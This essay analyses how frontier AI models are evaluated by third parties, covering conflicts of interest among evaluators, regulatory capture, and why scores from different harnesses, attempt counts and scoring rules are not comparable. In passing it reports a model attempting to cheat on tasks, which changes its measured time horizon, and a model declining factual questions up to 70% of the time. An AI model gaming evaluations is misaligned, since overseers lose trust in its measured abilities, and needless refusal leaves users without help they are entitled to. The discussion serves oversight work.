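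Even with these reservations, the result is strong enough to shift the burden of proof to those who want developers to keep choosing and paying their own evaluators. They should explain why AI evaluators would resist a temptation that certified engineers gave in to.

### Politics, delay and expertise

A public body can also be captured. The American accounting system is an uncomfortable example because the clearinghouse proposal is partly modelled on it. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after a series of scandals, to inspect the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, appoints all five of the board's members and approves its rules and budget. In January 2026 the Commission named four new members, including a chair who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects.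 Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts friendlier treatment of the industry. By September, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argued that there was reason to suspect inspectors were being pressured to overlook problems at the largest firms.

The episode shows how quickly whoever makes the appointments can change a regulator's character, although the suspicion is unproven and someone who knows the trade has to run such a board. A body that decides who may examine AI companies would be a more tempting target, because politicians and a handful of very rich companies care intensely about its decisions. CNBC reported that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". A government that takes this view could approve undemanding evaluators and give their work official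 backing, while a government hostile to one developer could keep sending it the harshest evaluators.

Openness offers some protection. The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection, and it issues more than 150 a year, so outsiders can at least notice when the results look too good. American testing of AI models is less open. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies face a lawsuit and criticism for revealing very little about how they test the most advanced models. Assigning evaluators by lottery would also help by preventing officials from choosing an evaluator as a favour, though they could still influence which names go into the draw.

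Delay is a more ordinary danger. An early version of AB 1405 would have opened California's registry in January 2027, but the final law allows until 2029. The EU published its Code in July 2025 and was still offering provisional views on evaluators 15 months later. In that time, the leading developers released several generations of models. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that when a harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can develop a test fastest should do so. They also warn that bureaucratic inertia slows public bodies in new fields. Assignment adds a step to every evaluation, and a developer waiting to release a model will press for that step to be short. If the body kept a roster of evaluators with contracts and security checks already in place, it could draw a name within a day.

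California's agency estimated that an earlier version of the public registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That is much less than the contributions Koivula and Tlaie have in mind, but it would pay only for a list and a way to file complaints.

Lack of expertise is the most serious of the three objections, because it affects the decision about who is qualified. Officials can't recognise a good evaluator unless they know what a good evaluation looks like, and specialists disagree about that. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on what the key risks are. Officials may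 therefore rely on what they can count, such as degrees, years in business and certificates, and approve whoever has the most.

Public bodies may also borrow expertise from the industry. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that Scale AI would help write the criteria and that developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Scale AI's main business was supplying training data for AI, so the developers it tested were also its likely customers, and public authorisation did not remove this conflict of interest.

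Governments hold classified information about biological weapons and cyberattacks that nobody else has. Thurnherr and colleagues think it is difficult, and sometimes impossible, for private organisations to work with such material on a large scale, but they add that much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance. This favours having government staff run the few tests that depend on secrets and assign the rest to outside evaluators.

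Choosing evaluators and paying them therefore seem safer powers to give a public body now than deciding who is qualified. They need little scientific judgement, and there is experimental evidence only for these two. The body could start by publishing modest minimum qualifications, then choose by lot among the evaluators that meet them, pay those evaluators from compulsory fees and decide what access they get. It could raise the minimum as repeat checks showed which evaluators do careful work.

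### The invented submission

The evaluator in the hypothetical case would fail under either plan that breaks the link between developer and evaluator, because the developer chose and paid it. The size of the fee wouldn't matter, nor would the fact that it was fixed. A clearinghouse could explain that the evaluator fails without accusing anyone of dishonesty, since the rule applies to every evaluator that a developer hires for itself.

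The test's position under the existing laws is less clear. The EU's scores would depend on the evaluator's expertise and its links with the developer, and the submission says too little about either. In California, the test probably wouldn't be a covered audit, because it examined the model's answers, not the company's compliance with state law. If it were covered, the two former employees would fall outside the 12-month rule by two months, and the fee would count as reasonable pay. A two-page report could hardly contain the evidence the law requires, although the evaluator could give the developer a longer version in private. The test wouldn't meet Illinois's requirements either, because nobody checked whether the developer had followed its safety framework.

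Besides judging the submission, a public body with power over access to the model could send a second evaluator, chosen by lot, to put the same 200 questions to the same version ten times each. A computer could collect the 2,000 answers in an afternoon. The second evaluator could then repeat the test with the safeguards off to find out what the model can answer without them. Most of the doubts about the first test, including those about the fee and the former employees, would no longer matter much, because nobody would have to rely on the first evaluator's results.

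To do this, the body also has to read tests it didn't assign. It should treat the four harmful answers as a tip from a possibly biased source and use them to decide which model to examine next.

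## Which ties disqualify an evaluator

A public body that picks evaluators by lot still has to decide who is eligible, and independence is the first thing people disagree about. When an evaluator has a tie to a developer, a regime can bar the evaluator, require disclosure, or require recusal, meaning the person with the tie steps back from some or all of the work while colleagues continue.

Disqualifying evaluators for their ties to developers excludes many qualified people because the field is so small. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A founder of the British consultancy Adelard added that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Suppose that a quarter of all qualified people have worked for a given developer in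 recent years. A randomly chosen team of six, the number METR has placed inside Anthropic, would have an 82% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.75⁶). Barring the whole team because of one member would therefore reject most teams, while recusing individuals would remove one or two people from the average team.

The most detailed criticism of current practice is in two blog posts that Bak-Coleman published on 28 November and 3 December 2026. The first traces the AI Evaluator Forum's ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two. The second compares AEF-1, the Forum's standard, with rules from medicine and scientific publishing. He shows that the ties exist, but not that any of them changed a finding. This is only a limited defence of the Forum, because readers usually can't tell whether a tie has changed a finding, which is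 why conflict rules exist.

### Ownership and payment

Shares are the easiest case. An evaluator who owns part of a developer may lose money by reporting a serious problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes holding no equity in the evaluated company in its definition of independence. A regime can bar shareholding without losing many evaluators, because most people can comply by selling. Former employees of an unlisted company may be unable to sell, and they would have to stay off evaluations of that company until they can.

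The ban also has to cover close relatives' ties. In a hypothetical example from Bak-Coleman, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an organisation that evaluates it. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal the gift.

Payment is harder to rule out because somebody has to fund the work. A ban on fees that depend on the findings wouldn't hurt honest evaluators. A ban on all fees from developers would leave the work to governments and to nonprofits with generous donors, and it wouldn't remove every incentive to please developers. METR refuses such fees, but it said in an earlier report that its free use of AI companies' products and its work with unreleased models gave it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. Until a neutral body pays evaluators, a regime would do better to allow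 fixed fees and require evaluators to disclose the amount and its share of their income.

An evaluator's other business with the developer can matter more than the fee for the evaluation. Accenture, a consulting firm, agreed in September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic while another part of the firm was helping Anthropic sell its AI tools to companies. According to NPR, neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. A firm as large as Accenture may well pass a test for financial dependence, since it could survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. The rule in the Forum's open letter is better because it excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. The field would lose little under this rule, since a large consultancy can choose between the two contracts.

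### Past and future jobs

Because AEF-1's question about employment includes the word "simultaneously", someone who resigned last week, just finished a consulting contract, or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman prefers the 48-month window used by the journal PNAS.

The 48-month rule governs what authors must disclose, and copying it would add a few lines to each report. Disqualifying evaluators for ties from the past 48 months, however, would exclude many of the people who know how developers build and test their models. The disclosure rule would work well alongside California's 12-month exclusion of people who were responsible for whatever the audit covers.

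Bak-Coleman gives three real cases:

- A co-author of Transluce's report on chatbots and mental distress had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI lists the same person as a contributor to its model report on GPT-4o, one of the models that Transluce tested.
- A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR, and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The former job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
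- One of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic during METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026.

Disclosure seems enough for the OpenAI consultant and the OpenAI researcher, unless either was judging their own earlier work. The job talks are more serious because an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to please the company now, whereas a former job may leave them with loyalty or a grudge.

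METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question, since the person didn't yet work for Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's link for the case leads to the disclosures in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. This counts in METR's favour and also shows that the question is badly worded.

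Disclosure alone was probably not enough for this assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to rely on the team's judgement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that most of the team, but not all, accepted the main estimate of a doubled pace. When a conclusion depends on how a few people weigh evidence that nobody else can see, one person's interest in a job matters more than it would in a test with published answers. Anthropic was also planning to list its shares that month, according to NDTV, so the public verdict on the company mattered more than usual.

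The published findings don't look softened to please Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" was more informative.

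The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant company tie join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Bak-Coleman cites this rule in connection with competitors, and it would work for job talks too. An evaluator in job talks with the company could analyse data and answer colleagues' questions while the rest of the team settled the conclusions. A stricter rule, like California's, forbids staff to seek a job with the company during the audit. That is reasonable for an assessment of a few weeks, but it might deter good recruits if evaluators stay inside a company for years, particularly if the developers pay much more.

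### Friends, relatives and shared offices

METR has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) says that METR is not, and argues that it would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

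The comparison describes METR's ties fairly. But applying the rule to AI evaluators would have a serious drawback, because a company can find another accountant much more easily than another METR. Gyges might reply that we should stop calling METR's work a meaningful check, whatever the reason for the shortage. But the accounting rule, as Gyges describes it, concerns relationships between particular people, so a regime can apply it to them without excluding the organisation. Someone whose partner works on safety at Anthropic could evaluate another company's model, or work on parts of the assessment that don't involve their partner.

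Ordinary friendships are too common to require recusal and too vague for a useful public list, and publishing who is dating whom would be unreasonably intrusive. An evaluator could instead have staff report their relationships privately to a colleague outside the project, then publish how many people reported one and what the organisation did about it. According to NPR, METR balances "required skills and potential bias" under a new conflict policy. That leaves a lot to METR's discretion, so readers need to know how METR has used it. The shared office is easier to fix, because an evaluator can move.

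### Donors

Because METR relies on donations, the question is also whether its donors have disqualifying ties. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a company founder's father invests in the company, and the father's charity then funds the organisation that evaluates it.

Naming an evaluator's donors helps only a little. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* about a United Nations panel that listed its funders but not the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and help in kind. They add that these omissions are not evidence of capture. An evaluator could reasonably publish all of these details, along with any large holding a major donor has in an AI company.

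Barring major donors with a large direct holding in the evaluated developer is more practical than barring everyone with a stake in AI. The broader rule would be nearly impossible to apply, because anyone with an ordinary pension fund owns some shares in companies that depend on AI. Even the narrower rule could close an evaluator that has one main funder, so the regime could allow such an evaluator a year or two to find others. If the same foundation supports three evaluators, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A donor could bias results in either direction, since some may give money out of concern about AI and expect alarming results.

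### The wish to be invited back

Every evaluator that hopes to work with a developer again has a reason to soften its criticism. Bak-Coleman rightly argues that AEF-1 can't address this, but his other remedies can't either. A regime can't bar evaluators from wanting more work, recusal would exclude everyone on the team, and a disclosure that applies to all evaluators doesn't help readers distinguish between them.

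The incentive has become quite explicit at Anthropic, which is setting up three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Starting a new partner with limited access is sensible, but SecureBio now has to criticise a company that will read the criticism before deciding whether to expand SecureBio's access and freedom to publish.

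METR's experience with Anthropic is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep working with it. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low but found that the company's evidence didn't adequately show this. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative. By August, Anthropic was giving METR extensive internal data, and in October it gave METR access similar to an employee's. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators, and dropping it would have embarrassed Anthropic. A small organisation might fare worse, and the public rarely hears about evaluators that a company didn't invite back.

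A company that approves individual team members puts the same pressure on each of them. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its embedded assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) A researcher who expects to need the company's approval again has a personal reason to avoid a dispute with it. Security concerns are a good reason to reject someone, so OpenAI could keep a veto on that ground and give the evaluator its reason in writing.

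Most of these remedies are duties for the developer. Anthropic could base the requirements for moving up a tier on security and competence, and publish them before the review begins. Contracts could cover several evaluations, and the company could explain publicly if it ends a contract early. Having a neutral body assign evaluators would go further, because the developer would no longer invite them.

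### Rivals as evaluators

AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that this ban doesn't expressly extend to competitors. OpenAI could therefore control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaching the ban, though the evaluator would still have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with a cardiology rule that treats a tie as relevant when the company's product "competes for use with a product addressed in the document".

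Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models and became one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors in November 2026. He says Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He also says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and he leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire raises two concerns when Goodfire evaluates Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, or OpenAI's secrets might reach Anthropic. The public usually worries that an evaluator will be too kind, so Anthropic's stake makes the result slightly more believable if Goodfire clears an OpenAI model. OpenAI has the most to lose from a leak or an unfair report, and it chose Goodfire anyway. A regime should bar evaluators that a competitor controls, but if a competitor holds only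 a small stake, it should just require disclosure of the stake's size and any board seat. Barring evaluators over small stakes would deprive OpenAI of one of the few organisations with Goodfire's expertise.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI may be a bigger problem than its investor. Mother Jones quotes the company's plan to use its platform to "monitor training runs, debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment". An evaluator that helps repair a model has an interest in finding that the repair worked. Bak-Coleman's list doesn't include this conflict, but California's law covers it by forbidding auditors to audit what they materially designed or built. OpenAI has three other assessors, so one of them could judge any model Goodfire helped fix, using Goodfire's analysis as evidence.

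In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer in tests of factual accuracy, in some cases up to 70% of the time.

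Under AEF-1, the tests would meet the condition on control, because neither company controlled the other. Every tester would have to answer yes to the question about working for a competitor, but that question is part of the disclosure requirements, so a yes doesn't seem to disqualify them. Two rivals could perhaps present their work as third-party evaluation if they disclosed enough, and a regime shouldn't allow this.

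The results are still useful. A developer's staff know a lot about how models fail, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3. Somebody else needs to check its criticism of GPT-4o, which is fairly easy for a model on public sale. Companies may also be lenient in an exchange like this one, because each knows that the other is writing a report about it, and both gain if the public concludes that the industry can police itself. A regime could therefore accept a competitor's test, clearly labelled as such, as evidence about particular behaviour, but not as the independent evaluation that a law or a pledge requires.

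### What the Forum could say in reply

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed him to AEF-1, which led to his second post. Neither the Forum nor its members appear to have answered the second post in public.

The best reply to Bak-Coleman is that AEF-1 has a general clause on disclosing relevant conflicts of interest. A pending job offer and a sister's shares are both obviously relevant, so an evaluator who didn't disclose either would breach AEF-1 whatever the checklist asked. Bak-Coleman leaves room for this reply, since he claims only that no *specific prompt* would catch his invented conflicts. He also compares AEF-1's roughly 19 pages unfavourably with the medical journal editors' single page, but a single page can hardly list every case either and must rely on a similar general duty.

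This answers the charge that AEF-1 permits people to hide such ties, but the checklist is still inadequate. People are bad at noticing their own conflicts of interest, and a reader who sees a "no" beside the employment question will assume there is nothing more to know. The general clause also does nothing about competitor control, which disclosure is too weak to remedy. The Forum could fix most of this by adding one prohibition and a few questions about jobs and consulting in the past 48 months, job negotiations, relatives' shares and major donors' holdings.

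### The invented submission

The two former employees in the biological weapons test should not disqualify the evaluator, but the report should mention them. Under a 48-month disclosure rule, it would have to state their former roles and the dates they left, which takes two sentences.

If either person still holds shares in the developer, they should have had no part in the test, whether they left 14 months or five years ago. If either helped to build the safeguards that the test examined, someone else should have graded the answers, even though California's 12 months have passed. If either is discussing a return to the company, they should have had no part in drawing the conclusions. If the regime finds none of these ties, it can disregard their past employment, and the knowledge they gained at the developer probably improved the test.

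The submission doesn't include answers to these questions, so the regime should ask. Any bias from the former employees would most likely have lowered the number of harmful answers, unless they left on bad terms. Until the regime knows more, it should treat the four harmful answers as a warning and be more skeptical of the 196 harmless ones. Two people with no connection to the developer could regrade all 200 in a day or so. That would settle the doubt about the grading, but not the doubt about who chose the questions.

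## When two evaluations can be compared

If the people who ran the biological weapons test have no conflicts of interest, and two independent graders regrade the 200 answers and reach the same grades, a regime can trust the 2% result. But if another developer reports 1%, the regime can't conclude that the other model is safer, because the two evaluators may have used quite different methods.

A regime can judge each result on its own if it only checks whether a model exceeds a fixed danger threshold. It needs matching conditions when it ranks models, tracks them over time, or lets a developer argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, as the EU's "similarly safe" exemption does.

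### What has to match

Scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to one company's index, which shows the model's accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics tests. That figure is not directly comparable with another model's score on the full MATH test.

A model's name can be just as vague. Sources call the same model "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", but only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a release. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suppliers may compress a model to save computing power, or limit how much text it can take in, so two evaluators can test the same model and measure materially different abilities. For tests before release, readers also need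 to know whether the developer released the version it tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' tests, records that Anthropic did its final rounds on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evaluators must also have had the same safeguards switched on. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters when SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so SecureBio's results describe what the model can do and shouldn't be compared with the invented 2%. A result with safeguards on can't be assumed to set even a lower limit, because removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards did better in two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training that makes a model stop refusing may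 also make it slightly less capable.

The biggest difference between two evaluations of agents is often the harness, which controls what goes into the prompt, how the model calls its tools, what happens after an error, and when the run stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

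The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, found a much larger gap in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that surrounds the model during the test, which favours no company. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Both scores are genuine, but the foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models. If a table listed Astra's 99.9% beside another model's score on the Standard harness, readers would credit Astra with 37 points that came from the harness.

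Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's abilities, includes setting how long the model may reason before it answers. OpenAI runs its safety tests, on subjects such as disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens at that setting. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Each choice suits its purpose, but nobody could sensibly compare OpenAI's results with those of a developer that chose the opposite settings.

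The ranking of two models can depend on the settings used to test them. In the results table for a set of biology tests published by Edison Scientific, Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview scores 0.564 with tools and high reasoning effort, but 0.404 in its basic form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.471 with tools and high effort, which is below Google's first score and above its second. Edison labels every row with its setting, so a careful reader can avoid comparing scores from different settings.

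#### One try or twenty

In the invented test, the number of attempts could change the result more than any of this. The evaluator asked each question only once. Suppose a second evaluator gives the same model 20 tries at each question and counts a question as failed if any answer is harmful. If each try has an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, the share of failed questions is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 95% interval around the 2% runs from about 0.8% to 5%, so the share could be anywhere from 15% to 64%.

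If the average risk of a harmful answer is 2% per try, the expected share of questions that draw one within 20 tries is at most 33%. It reaches 33% when every question carries the same 2% risk. If four questions always draw a harmful answer and the other 196 never do, the share after 20 tries is still 2%. An evaluator who tries each question only once can't distinguish between these two models. A patient attacker can get a harmful answer to almost any question from the first model, while the developer of the second has four questions to fix.

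Nobody can convert a result from one attempt into a result from 20. The reverse is easy if the evaluator has recorded every attempt, because a reader can average the outcomes. A regime that can't make evaluators agree on a number of attempts should therefore ask them to make several and report the outcome of each.

#### What counts as a success

A change in scoring rule alone can reverse a ranking. Under METR's usual rule, which counts attempts at cheating as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. It was 71 hours when METR left those attempts out and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes.

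A model that never cheated and had a horizon of 50 hours under every rule would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule and below it under the other two. None of the rules is obviously right, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task but has shown some skill at getting round obstacles. A regime should choose its rule before it sees any results, apply it to every model, and publish how many attempts the rule affected.

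Scoring can go wrong on simple multiple-choice tests too. An evaluator can let the model write its answer, or can read off the probability the model gives to each option. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a spread of 56 points for a Qwen model when the prompt's layout didn't match where the software looked for the answer. Switching between the two scoring methods changed the score by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, and the study didn't establish why.

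A matched comparison can also hide a real difference if the test is too easy. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. The model picks one correct answer per question in this version, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that 59% may be about as high as a model can get on the easier version. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the answer format may not fully explain why the models' scores differed only on the harder one.

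Human baselines need the same care. A score of 60% means little until readers know how experts did on the same questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no expert scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added them from other publications. The model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which makes the model look better. The experts' time, tools and pay also matter, because bored or hurried experts score lower and make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

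### How large a difference has to be

No two evaluations match in every detail, so a regime has to decide which mismatches to accept. That depends on the size of the difference in scores it is trying to explain. A small change in the prompt can easily produce a one-point lead but usually can't produce a 30-point one.

Two models' scores can differ quite a lot by chance alone. ISED's guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers isn't clearly better. ISED therefore wants confidence intervals in almost every evaluation.

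These intervals mostly reflect which questions happened to be chosen. To measure how much a model's own answers vary, evaluators have to run the same test again. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra with identical settings. The model's average score changed by at most 0.4 points between runs, but its score on an individual task changed by 5.9 points on average. A regime can therefore put some trust in an average over many tasks and much less in a comparison on a single task.

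*InfoOrgBench* also provides the best evidence that the harness sometimes has little effect on scores. For seven of the nine models, changing the harness moved the score by at most 2.3 points. The largest change was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. Readers could trust the broad ranking on this test without knowing the harness, but not the order of two models a point apart.

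Other tests give much bigger effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites one study in which scores varied by 23.8 points across six harnesses, and another in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. Part of that variation probably comes from poor installation. In the second study, one harness scored 19.1% when the researchers had connected it minimally to the benchmark and 73.4% when they had connected it fully. An evaluator who sees a large gap between two harnesses should first check that both were working.

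A regime can't know in advance which kind of test it has. The simplest precaution is to run the test on a few models twice under the same conditions and once under different ones, publish how much the scores change, and treat models whose scores differ by less than that as tied.

### STREAM's rules for reports

Many mismatches do little harm if readers can see them. STREAM, which stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. It doesn't cover red teaming or uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

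1. *Threat relevance* (three criteria). The report explains which ability the test measures and who might misuse it, states which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks that ability, and gives a sample question with an answer.
2. *Test construction, grading and scoring* (nine). The report gives the number of questions, the answer format and the origin of the answer key. If people graded the answers, it describes them, their instructions and how often they agreed. If a model did, it names the model, describes the instructions and states whether anybody checked the grades.
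3. *Model elicitation* (three). This group covers the exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, including the limits on time and text.
4. *Model performance* (three). The report gives average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions, for instance with different tools.
5. *Baseline performance* (five). If people took the test, the report describes who they were, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. If nobody did, it explains why and offers another point of comparison.
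6. *Results interpretation* (five). The developer states its conclusion about the risk and what evidence would have overturned it. It also predicts how the model might improve in the next few months, gives the time its staff had to consider the results before release, and describes any serious disagreement.

A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. To earn the half point, the report must include everything on a list of minimum details. For the criterion on model version, for example, the developer must state whether it tested the version it released and which safeguards were on. A developer that tested only an earlier version gets the full point if it also estimates how much the two versions differ in ability. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent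 party who vouches for it.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. They list 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so fewer apply to any one test. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

Two reports could meet this standard and still not be comparable, because STREAM lets each developer use its own harness, safeguards and number of runs as long as it describes them. Scores also depend only on the reporting, so a thorough description of a bad test can get full marks. But a reader with two complete reports could at least work out whether the tests match and, if they don't, in which direction the difference probably skews the results.

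#### What three reports left out

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors then settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

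None of the reports came close to meeting all the criteria, even counting those met only partly. In the o3 report, the account of one test of laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the account of another test met 8 of 22. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The reports had different gaps. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no intervals. Reed and colleagues therefore also looked at how well the best of the three reports treated each criterion. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were partly satisfied at best. A developer that matched the best report on each criterion would have improved a lot but still fallen well short of the standard.

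No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing account of elicitation is the biggest obstacle to comparison, because a low score may mean that the model is weak or that testers put little effort into eliciting its capabilities. Developers may have withheld these details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, but that reason justifies withholding a prompt more than it justifies withholding the number of attempts.

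The study covers three reports that came out before STREAM existed, so it can't show what developers do now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later model reports. With a second round of scores, we could tell whether the standard has changed anything.

A regime that required reports to meet all 28 STREAM criteria in 2025 would have rejected three of the best in the industry, along with every useful result in them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes far fewer requirements for academic papers. Journals would reject a paper without review if it failed to state the exact model version, its capability tier and, where relevant, whether reasoning mode was on. This would add about two sentences to most papers. A safety regime also needs at least the safeguards, the harness, the number of attempts and the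 scoring rule, but a developer could still fit everything into a paragraph. The regime could require that paragraph and use STREAM to score the rest of the report.

### Advice from the international network

Unlike STREAM, which is about what developers should write down, the International Network's guidance of July 2026 is about how evaluators should run the test. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and refers readers to it for further detail on most topics. The network wrote the guidance to complement NIST's, with more specific advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". The guidance is voluntary, but the British institute hopes that agreement between institutes will make evaluations easier to compare, according to its announcement, *International evaluation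 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The network takes three principles from NIST. A test should allow meaningful comparisons, resemble real use, and not cost too much. These principles can conflict. An evaluator who wants to know how a bank's chatbot behaves should use the bank's own instructions to the model, but another bank will have different instructions, which makes the two results harder to compare.

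Apart from its advice to keep the scoring constant, the International Network's most useful practical rule is to divide the questions into three separate groups. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70% to 80% of the total, and report their result on the remaining 20% to 30%, which they haven't looked at. This is needed because an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score on a set of questions goes up has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, and one who spends a month on this will get a higher score than one who spends a day.

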